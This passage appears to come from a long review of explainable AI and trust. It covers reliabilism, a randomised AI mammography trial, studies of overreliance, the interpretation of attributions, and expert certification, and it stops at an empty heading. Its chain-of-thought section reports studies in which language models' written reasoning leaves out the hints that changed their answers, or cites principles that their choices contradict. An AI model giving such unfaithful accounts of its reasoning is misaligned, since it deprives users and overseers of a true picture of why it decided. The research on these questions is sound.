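Juan Durán has developed the case for reliability into computational reliabilism, the theory that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's outputs, without seeing inside it, if it produces scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe three kinds of evidence for this: the system's technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice behind it, and debate among scientists about its results. They illustrate the debate with baricitinib, a drug that BenevolentAI's system identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19.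 Scientists could debate the drug's risks without seeing inside the system. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team using the system then urged caution for those patients.

Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanation tools need justifying themselves. If we use one program to explain another, we need grounds for trusting the explanation, and a third program would need the same justification. This is a good argument against explanations added afterwards, but it doesn't apply to models that people can read directly. Durán and Pozzi admit that their own theory has difficulties. Under it, a diagnostic system that wrongly tells one cancer patient she is healthy still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether her doctors may go on relying on it. Evaluators may also have only a few kinds of evidence and give them too much weight.

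Durán and Pozzi agree with Baier that trust takes more than reliance. They call the rest an "extra factor", such as the goodwill or commitment that patients expect of a doctor. They give the example of a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. They are willing to call it reliable, but argue that a judge who sentenced someone for the curvature of their nose would violate that person's rights. Buijsman reads Durán's earlier work with Karin Jongsma more strictly, as implying that such a system would not even be reliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. On both readings, the reason to reject the system is something other than its accuracy score.

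### A randomised trial without explanations

For breast screening, there is now evidence much closer to what drug regulators ask for. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whom the researchers divided into two groups at random. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the other, software first estimated the risk of cancer. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, one radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with decision support from the software. These were the results:

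| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists who used AI found a larger share of the cancers, raised no more false alarms, and had less reading to do. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

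The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5% mostly because screening found more cancers, some of which might never have made the woman ill. If the 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women that screening missed in the AI group were 19.5% of the total, then screening found about 6.4 per 1,000, compared with about 5.0 in the other group by the same calculation. But Gommers and colleagues also found that fewer cancers with unfavourable characteristics were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, which suggests that some of the earlier detection was useful. The results do not establish whether fewer women will die.

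This is strong evidence for London's position, because comparing the two groups measured the benefit without anyone having to explain why the software rated a particular mammogram as high-risk.

In a related argument about single cases, Robbins says that if software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can confirm or refute the result, so an explanation would add nothing of ethical value. But doctors don't usually biopsy moles that the software classifies as harmless, and a patient whose cancer it missed may find out much later. The Swedish researchers could count cancers that screening had not found because they followed the women afterward, but a clinic that checks only positive results will not learn how many cancers the software misses.

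### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Gommers and colleagues tested radiologists and software together in an ordinary screening programme, and their result may not hold elsewhere. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The software was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists detected 81% of the cancers without it and 75% with it, missing 39 they had found before and finding 16 they had missed. They also correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women with the software, up from 67%. The experiment shows that AI support can make radiologists miss more cancers in one setting, even though it helps them find more in another. It doesn't predict results in practice, because no screening clinic sees cancer in half its patients.

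Buijsman's main reply to London rests on the point that the benefits of an accurate system depend on how people use it. In one experiment he describes, people who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews on their own were right 55.5% of the time, while those advised by a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. Overreliance can be just as harmful. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system spent less time and effort on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

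These experiments show that an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that in several studies, attributions and counterfactuals improved people's decisions little or not at all. He still expects good explanations to help, because a few designed for a particular task did reduce overreliance. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based objection to using it instead of a less accurate process that people can explain. The Swedish programme looks like such a case.

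### Fair results and fair grounds

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance for a minority. Robbins mentions software that classified moles well overall but did badly on dark skin. If such a system is right for 95% of 900 light-skinned patients and 60% of 100 dark-skinned patients, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. Testing each group separately reveals the problem without any explanation of the model. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued more generally in 2020 that people can find discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups.

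That is a good way to audit a bank, but an individual applicant can't use it to find out whether she was refused on fair grounds. Buijsman traces this disagreement to different ideas of a just procedure. John Rawls thought that a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie object that defendants must also have a chance to be heard, even when it wouldn't change the verdict. If they are right, decisions made with an accurate but opaque model can still be unjust, because people can't answer a case against them that they haven't heard.

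How far accuracy can justify an opaque model depends on the decision. A woman being screened for breast cancer and her clinic both want to know whether she has it, so better detection serves them both. A loan applicant and a bank have partly opposed interests, and a model that reliably protects the bank's money may do so on grounds that the applicant could reasonably reject. The mammography trial therefore gives little support to opaque models in credit, even if they predict defaults extremely well.

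### Explaining a decision without explaining the tool

Buijsman thinks people need to be able to explain the final decision, and that they can sometimes do so even when an opaque system contributed to it. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which possibilities a doctor should consider and which further tests would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it to the patient without mentioning the AI.

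Another of his examples is a health insurer that screens claims with a model. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically, and an employee examines the rest without using the model. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can give reasons for it. A bank could do the same by letting a model approve loans but never refuse them.

This solution is attractive, but it leaves some of the opaque system's influence unexplained. Two people might submit equally doubtful claims, and the insurer might pay one automatically while an employee examines and rejects the other. The second person can get good reasons for the rejection, but no explanation of why only her claim was examined. The sepsis doctor can explain her diagnosis from the tests she ordered, but if the system never suggested the test that mattered, the omission may go unnoticed. The arrangement works best when people check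 a sample of the cases the system didn't flag, as the insurer does.

### Justification instead of mechanism

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that the people affected need a justification, which an account of the mechanism would not give them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease donates blood so that the service will test it. His wish to know explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

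Courts draw the same distinction. An American appeal judge reviewing a trial judge's decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what actually led the trial judge to the decision. Babic and colleagues want something similar for Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. An attribution would not tell him why his place is fair. A justification would appeal to considerations such as how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long the patient would live afterwards, and it might rule out any use of race. Babic and colleagues want people, not programs, to do this moral reasoning.

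Transparency can't replace justification. A simple, readable queue algorithm could weigh all the right factors but also reduce a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who can see how it works can see that it penalizes patients for something irrelevant and shouldn't be trusted.

A good justification may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A trial judge gives her own reasons and has to stand by them, but a hospital that defends Tom's place afterwards might find respectable medical reasons for a position the model gave him because of a proxy for race. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would care about evidence of a bribe. Evidence of racial bias should matter in the same way. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that flags someone as a dangerous criminal because of race. Even if the person is dangerous, race cannot justify the flag.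 Whoever justifies a decision must therefore know enough about how the model reached it to rule out forbidden grounds.

Still, a justification can give Robbins's loan applicant what she was missing. Besides telling her that debt payments take up 45% of her income, the bank could show her that borrowers above 40% have defaulted three times as often as others, and explain why it considers that a fair reason to refuse. She can understand and dispute this without knowing anything about the model. But to check whether the figures are right and whether the model decided on that basis, she needs someone who can examine the bank's system.

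## How lay people and specialists read technical explanations

Anyone who examines the bank's model on behalf of the refused applicant will usually work from a technical explanation, such as an attribution or a counterfactual. The bank could also send that explanation directly to the applicant. In studies, both lay people and specialists often misread such explanations.

### Predicting a model's verdict

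*GANterfactual* compared three ways of explaining a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Two were attribution methods. LIME highlighted the image patches that contributed most to the model's prediction, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) produced a heatmap. The third was a counterfactual, in which a second network redrew the X-ray to make cloudy lungs clearer or clear lungs cloudier, so that the model would give the opposite prediction.

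The researchers analysed data from 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one kind of explanation for 12 X-rays, with a slider that faded the original image into the explanation. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, predicted the model's diagnosis and then learned the model's answer. The model was wrong about half of the X-rays, so predicting its answer was a different task from making the right diagnosis. At the end, participants described what they thought the model based its diagnoses on and rated their trust in it and their satisfaction with the explanations.

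People who saw counterfactuals predicted the model's verdicts much better than either attribution group, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of people in either attribution group. The counterfactual group also described the model more accurately. The model's verdicts depended heavily on how cloudy the lungs were, but people who saw attributions often mentioned other parts of the image, such as the spine or abdomen.

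This is good evidence that lay people find counterfactual images, which show what would change the model's prediction, easier to read than attribution maps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. But the task favoured counterfactuals because the redrawn image always moved towards the opposite prediction. A participant who saw the lungs clear up could infer that the model had predicted pneumonia without understanding why. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the attribution maps helped at all.

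### Feeling informed and deciding better

People who saw LIME's highlighted patches trusted the model about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, although they were much worse at predicting its behavior. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%. Judging from the published statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit.

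To decide better, people have to follow an AI system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the two separately. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from a language model that was right about 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also saw the model's written explanations:

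| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the advice when it was right** | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| **Rejected the advice when it was wrong** | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The small drop in the second row could be due to chance. Overall, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but they did so by making people follow the AI's advice more often. Because the advice was right three times out of four, anything that made people follow it more often would improve their results. Even the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the AI.

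Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations did not improve accuracy. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain income. Some saw only a language model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

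A bank that gave its clerks such explanations might therefore see them overrule the model less often, and mistake this for better understanding.

### Reading more than an explanation contains

Unlike the clerk, the applicant has to work out what a decision about her means. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Some test questions were impossible to answer from the explanation, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

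People who saw only an attribution answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the attribution contained the information needed. When it didn't, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time.

Interviews with nine other people showed how they filled the gaps. One reasoned that because three inputs had counted against the applicant, their values must be low and need raising. But an attribution shows how much an input counted, not whether to raise or lower it. By the interviewee's reasoning, the woman whose debts took 0.3 off her score should borrow more. She would know from common sense not to, but she might not know whether to hold more or fewer credit cards.

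Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw three kinds side by side, they tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed.

A chatbot did better by telling people why the explanation they had couldn't answer their question, which raised recognition of the attribution's limits from 28.7% to 49.7%. Recognition rose to 65.7% with a second version of the chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could. Participants took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something they could apply to new cases. Both chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one. The extra time may explain part of their advantage, but it can't explain the difference between the two versions, which took about the same time.

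These results are encouraging for expert intermediaries, who could correct misreadings in the same way. But even with the better chatbot, people missed about a third of the limits.

### Contesting a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving the affected person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. It assumes that this person is a layperson. None of the experiments above asked participants to try to overturn a refusal, so they do not show whether explanations help people do this.

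In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanation methods provide weak grounds for challenging a decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan, and LIME indicates that asking for a larger one would improve her chances. That seems absurd, and if her intuition is right, the model is wrong about some similar cases, though it may still be right about her. The bank could therefore admit that the result is odd and stand by its refusal.

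They identify three kinds of evidence that should make a bank reverse a decision by its own standards:

- The bank has wrong information about her, such as a loan that she has already repaid.
- It has neglected further facts that would outweigh the ones it used.
- Other models with equally good support give conflicting predictions about her.

The applicant may be able to supply the first two herself if the bank tells her what information it used. The third would require an expert to build and compare several models.

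Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the bank's own standards, which limits their conclusion. The Finnish case depended on the use of forbidden grounds, so the man didn't have to prove that he would have repaid the loan.

### Specialists misread explanations too

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to overtrust and misuse the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Xuan and colleagues mention a related study by Collaris and colleagues, which found that practitioners' expectations of attributions did not consistently match the methods' assumptions.

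More recent studies suggest that the problem persists. The participants in *FINCH* (2025) all had a lot of experience with machine learning and already knew SHAP. They tried a new chart meant to show how several inputs jointly affect a prediction. With some help they learned to use most of it, but all of them struggled with the part that displayed the interaction between inputs, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. This was a small test of an unfamiliar chart, so it is weak evidence of how well they read SHAP. But the clerk whose screen shows "income: 0" needs to know about these interactions.

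Specialists in other fields have different difficulties. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, then analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged how well an explanation complied with European data protection law largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights. A data scientist may know how SHAP divides up a score but not what would count as a legal error, and a lawyer may have the opposite problem.

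*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes a similar gap: engineers may believe that a ranked list of influential inputs explains the model, while decision-makers want to know what would happen if they changed something and whether they can rely on the data.

There is much less evidence on whether explanations improve specialists' decisions than lay people's. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI used lay people or crowd workers. Medicine is an exception. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians and found that attributions improved clinicians' perceptions of AI more clearly than their decisions.

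### When explanations disagree

An expert who reads each explanation correctly may still have to choose between them. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model output, and that data scientists often resolved these conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

The refused applicant's scores show how methods can disagree without anyone making an error. One method might start with a typical applicant and put in each of the woman's details separately. Another might start with her actual application and replace each detail separately with a typical one. With only two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of these two methods:

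| Method | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| **Put each detail into a typical application** | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Shapley value** | 0 | −0.3 |
| **Replace each detail in her application** | −0.1 | −0.4 |

All three methods attribute the refusal mostly to her debts, so an expert could report that with some confidence. But the methods differ on whether her income helped, hurt or made no difference. If she wants to know what to change, the last row is the relevant one because it starts from her real situation. It shows that she would get the loan if only her debts were changed to a typical level, but not if only her income were.

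The expert therefore has to choose a method that fits the applicant's question, and her choice affects what the applicant believes about the decision. Sudjianto and Burakov later found that changing only the comparison group can change the leading reason for a refusal, which makes the choice harder. If the bank employs the expert, she could choose whichever correct explanation embarrasses it least. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision-makers often have little incentive to provide evidence that people could use against them.

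She could avoid choosing by passing on several explanations, but people may draw the wrong conclusion when these agree. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two extra assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. They had selected the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but people followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. Overall, participants who saw the extra assessments rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't.

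These were partial verdicts rather than attributions, but an expert who reports that three methods agree runs a similar risk. If all three attribute the refusal to the applicant's debts, their agreement is evidence about how the model works, but not evidence that the refusal is right.

### Reasoning written by language models

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which seems to remove the need for translation. Many now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

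To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so not all models have low rates.

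Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts that models wrote before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. An expert who can read the full reasoning may therefore learn things that a customer who sees only the answer will miss.

The exact rates depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, raise the different objection that models will stop following planted hints as they improve, and the test will no longer reveal much.

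They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. An observer sees, for example, a model's verdict on one patient and predicts its verdict on another who differs in one or two respects, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

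If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it scores about 27%, because accuracy rose by 8 of a possible 30 points. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

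5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, which the stated principle doesn't explain.

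The observers in this study were other language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people using yes/no questions and explanations from the older model GPT-4, and found that the explanations helped them too.

An explanation can improve people's predictions of a model's decisions on average and still leave out the factor that matters most to one person. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications, and one applicant's file contains a note that another lender turned her down. The model's written reasoning might discuss only her debts, even though the model would have approved her without the note. An expert can check for this by deleting the note and running the model again. If the decision changes, the note influenced it and the written reasoning left that out.

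### What a translator has to do

Even a competent and honest expert may fail to get an explanation across. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows a certain number of concepts, *N<sub>R</sub>*, and the listener shares some of them, *N<sub>K</sub>*. The explainer tries one concept after another until she finds a shared one that she can build on. In the simplest version of the model, the expected number of attempts is

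$$E(T)=\frac{N_R}{N_K+1}$$

If the expert knows 100 concepts and the applicant shares four of them, the expert will need 20 attempts on average, or five if the applicant shares 19. Because each attempt takes time, it can be rational for both to give up before they succeed. The applicant then has to decide whether to trust the expert without understanding her.

The model overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the expert searches blindly. A good adviser would first ask the applicant what she wants to know. If she wants to get a loan next time, the adviser should look for a counterfactual she could realistically achieve. If she suspects a mistake, she needs to see the information the bank used about her. An attribution is useful if she asks what counted most, but the adviser should say whom it compares her with and mention any disagreement between methods that affects the answer.

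The chatbot experiment suggests that the adviser should also explain what each answer doesn't settle. She might say, "Your debts were the main reason for the low score. That doesn't tell us whether the bank was right to refuse you." To check the applicant's understanding, she could ask what would happen to the score if the applicant's income changed but her debts stayed the same, which would reveal much more than asking whether the explanation was clear.

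To do this work, the adviser needs both the bank's explanation and enough access to the model to change the inputs, run it again and compare the results with what the bank has told the applicant.

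## The proposal that certified experts explain AI to the public

An adviser with that much skill and access could help the refused applicant understand one decision. González (2024), in *¿Puede la IA ser confiable?*, gives experts a much larger role. González, a philosopher at the University of Chile, asks whether AI can be trustworthy in everyday life. He answers that it can, if certified experts understand it and teach everyone else. His argument builds on Floridi's five principles and goes roughly like this:

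1. People distrust AI mainly because they fear that machines will replace them and are uncertain what will happen next.
2. People who understand AI well enough will be less uncertain, so explicability can dispel the irrational part of their distrust.
3. Lay people already defer to experts about things they can't find out for themselves. Experts settle what counts as water, for example, and everyone else learns from them how to use the word.
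4. Institutions such as universities certify who the experts are.
5. Certified AI experts can therefore teach the public when an AI system is trustworthy and who is accountable if it goes wrong.

Under González's proposal, experts need to understand an AI system well enough to explain who is accountable when it fails, and the public has to trust their expertise. The proposal doesn't require perfect transparency, and González accepts that some distrust is reasonable, for example when companies use AI only for profit.

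### Calming people down

González traces the fear of replacement to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who designed calculating machines because people made too many mistakes in numerical tables. González explains today's distrust by citing psychological research on "intolerance of uncertainty", which links uncertainty to worry and repeated checking for reassurance. But that research concerns conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders, so it makes his explanation plausible but doesn't show that uncertainty is why people distrust AI.

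Understanding a system may not make people less afraid of it. A translator who learns how well a translation program works may have more reason to worry about her job. The refused loan applicant wants to know whether the bank treated her properly, and isn't afraid of being replaced. If the bank's model penalises people for their mother tongue, a good explanation should lower her trust in the bank.

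González expects experts to warn people when a program threatens their autonomy, but he also wants them to neutralise fears he considers hype, including the fear that AI puts humanity at risk. He reports in the same paper that AI researchers disagree about this, with some predicting peace and prosperity and others recession or even extinction. Because there are qualified researchers on both sides, the public can't use qualifications to decide whom to believe.

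An expert whose job is to reassure people also has a motive that competes with following the evidence. Di Nucci (2025) presents this as a paradox in *Trusting Experts?*: if a good scientist cares only about evidence, then one who also cares about public trust is less trustworthy for that reason. Di Nucci admits that he hasn't defended the premise, and it seems too strong. A doctor can explain a diagnosis carefully because she wants her patient to believe it, without distorting anything.

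The danger depends more on how the expert's employer measures success. If a bank pays its adviser according to how many refused customers leave satisfied, she will earn the most by reassuring the ones it has treated badly. A better measure would be whether people trust good systems more than bad ones after talking to her.

### What people get by deferring

González takes the example of water from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who described a division of linguistic labour in 1975. Someone can use the word "water" correctly without being able to test a sample, because she belongs to a community that includes people who can. González thinks the public could learn to recognise trustworthy AI in the same way.

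People can learn little about how something works by deferring to an expert's verdict. Someone who learns from a chemist that a liquid is water has not learned any chemistry. Likewise, if an expert tells the applicant that the bank's model is safe, she still doesn't know how it works.

Safety and fairness also differ from water because they depend partly on human interests. González quotes a definition of natural kinds as kinds that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Water is such a kind, and chemists have authority over what it is because they are best placed to investigate it. But whether a credit model is fair depends partly on how much weight the losses of wrongly refused borrowers should get.

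In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an authority on which design choices are fair. Nguyen's example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. Developers of such systems have to decide whether to use data on people's social and economic status, which improves predictions but seems to violate equality before the law.

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the best-known defence of deferring to experts. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) quotes a 1985 passage in which Hardwig imagines a layman who hasn't investigated a question, isn't competent to, can't assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thought the layman could still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and that his belief would then be rationally justified, even though he couldn't defend it on its merits.

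This seems right, and it supports González's claim that the public can reasonably accept expert verdicts. But suppose an honest auditor tells the applicant that the bank's model is fair. She has good reason to believe it, yet she still doesn't know that the bank counted a loan she repaid last week. Deference works well when a person needs only the answer, such as whether her tap water is safe to drink, but badly when she needs the reasons in order to correct or contest something.

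González writes that if experts conclude that a program is safe, the public should have "the same knowledge". On Hardwig's account, the public would share only the conclusion. The experts could also be wrong, so their agreement is evidence that a system deserves trust, not the guarantee González suggests it is. If they all overlook that a pneumonia model rates asthmatic patients as low-risk, a hospital that follows the model will send those patients home.

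### Choosing between experts

Hardwig described a lay person's trust in an expert as blind, or at least partially blind. If he was right, González's public couldn't tell good experts from bad ones. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that lay people can often find some evidence about which expert to believe, and lists five kinds:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
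2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Lay people can rarely judge technical arguments directly, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick and fluent answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

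Agreement between experts is worth less than it seems if they are not independent. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model is fair, *X* the event that one auditor says it is, and *Y* the event that a second auditor agrees. The strength of their combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \lnot H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\lnot H)}$$

The first fraction compares how likely the first auditor is to approve the model if it is fair with how likely they are to approve it if it is not. The second fraction does the same for the second auditor, given that the first has already approved the model.

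Suppose the applicant initially thinks the model is equally likely to be fair or unfair. The first auditor approves 90% of fair models and 30% of unfair ones, so his approval is three times as likely if the model is fair, and it raises the probability that the model is fair from 50% to 75%. If a second auditor has the same error rates but makes her errors independently, her approval triples the odds again, to nine to one, which is a probability of 90%. If she approves whatever he approves, her approval adds no information and the probability stays at 75%. The same is true if she approves only 80% of the models he approves, provided she is just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right.

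Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Experts who examine AI systems could have a similar problem even if they don't defer to one another. If every auditor relies on test data that the bank selected, they may all miss the same fault, and ten approvals will provide little more evidence than one.

Lay people can often obtain evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap doesn't prove that company money changed the conclusions, since companies might have sponsored more promising drugs, but it is a good reason to ask who is paying the expert.

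Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right gives people who can't follow her methods some reason to trust her.

Checking an expert's claims is harder with credit models. If an expert says that a bank is turning away reliable borrowers, nobody can find out whether those people would repay unless someone lends them money. Other claims are easier to check, such as a warning that the model's predictions will get worse when interest rates rise.

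González relies mainly on credentials. Goldman treats these as a special case of agreement, in which certifiers confirm that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health professions and found their real expertise very doubtful despite their many credentials.

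### Certified to understand what?

González considers the objection that some people pass for AI experts only because they have impressed their community. He compares them to a fake doctor, who counts as a doctor until somebody proves that her diplomas are forged. This reply addresses fraud, but not the more common problem that someone with genuine diplomas may not understand the system she is explaining.

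As Di Nucci points out, qualifications are only evidence of expertise. A degree in machine learning is evidence that its holder can train and test models, but not that she has examined the model a particular bank uses, let alone the version that refused a particular applicant. It may not even show that she reads explanations correctly, since the data scientists whom Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed often misused interpretability tools.

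The applicant's questions also span machine learning, lending and discrimination law, and few people have mastered all three. In another paper, Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that each field has its own way of reasoning, so even a well-educated specialist in one cannot tell real experts from fake ones in another. If that is even partly true, a computer science department can't by itself certify that someone is fit to explain credit refusals.

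González's requirement that experts "grasp how AI systems work" can mean that they know how engineers train AI models in general, or that they know why a particular model refused a particular applicant. Any competent specialist can have the general knowledge, but for many models nobody knows why the model made a particular decision.

His proposal works best when a system is opaque because people lack the training to understand it. Certification does not give an expert the right to see a company's files, or give meaning to calculations that have none. Putnam's chemist can analyse a sample of water completely, but an engineer may have no comparable way to analyse a credit model. She can change the inputs, look for patterns in the errors and report what she finds, but she should not tell the public that she understands the model as a chemist understands water.

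*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) tells a story of certified professionals passing on the output of a system they don't understand. After a gruelling series of chemotherapy treatments had removed a woman's cancer, her doctors told her that an AI system predicted a much lower risk of recurrence if she had another round. She found them very pushy, even though they could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what its prediction was based on or when it had last been evaluated.

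The story is a single anecdote from one author's friend, so it can't establish how often this happens. But these doctors had excellent credentials, and the woman was deferring to them as González recommends. Their medical training qualified them to explain chemotherapy, but it also gave their advice more authority than their knowledge of the AI system justified. She also had to weigh a lower risk of recurrence against the misery of more treatment, and no expert could make that judgement for her.

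### Naming who is responsible

González's experts are meant to supply both parts of explicability. Intelligibility seems the more natural part for an expert to supply, and she can supply some of it by describing what kind of model the bank uses, finding counterfactuals and correcting misreadings. How much she can explain depends on the model.

She can also help with accountability by finding out who made which choices. Perhaps a software company built the model, the bank's risk department set the cutoff at 0.5, and a manager approved it despite a warning about missing data. This work takes access to contracts and emails more than mathematical skill. Because González asks only that experts be able to explain who is accountable, this part of his proposal could succeed even when the model is too complicated to understand.

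But naming the person responsible for a refusal doesn't make that person accountable. Someone who is accountable can be made to justify the refusal, correct it if it was wrong, and accept the consequences. A court or regulator may have the power to enforce this, but an expert usually doesn't. She is accountable for her own report, and her professional body might withdraw her certificate if she was careless. The bank should remain accountable for the refusal. Otherwise it could answer every complaint by saying that a certified expert had approved the model, and the applicant would have to pursue the expert as well as the bank.

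### When experts have to justify themselves

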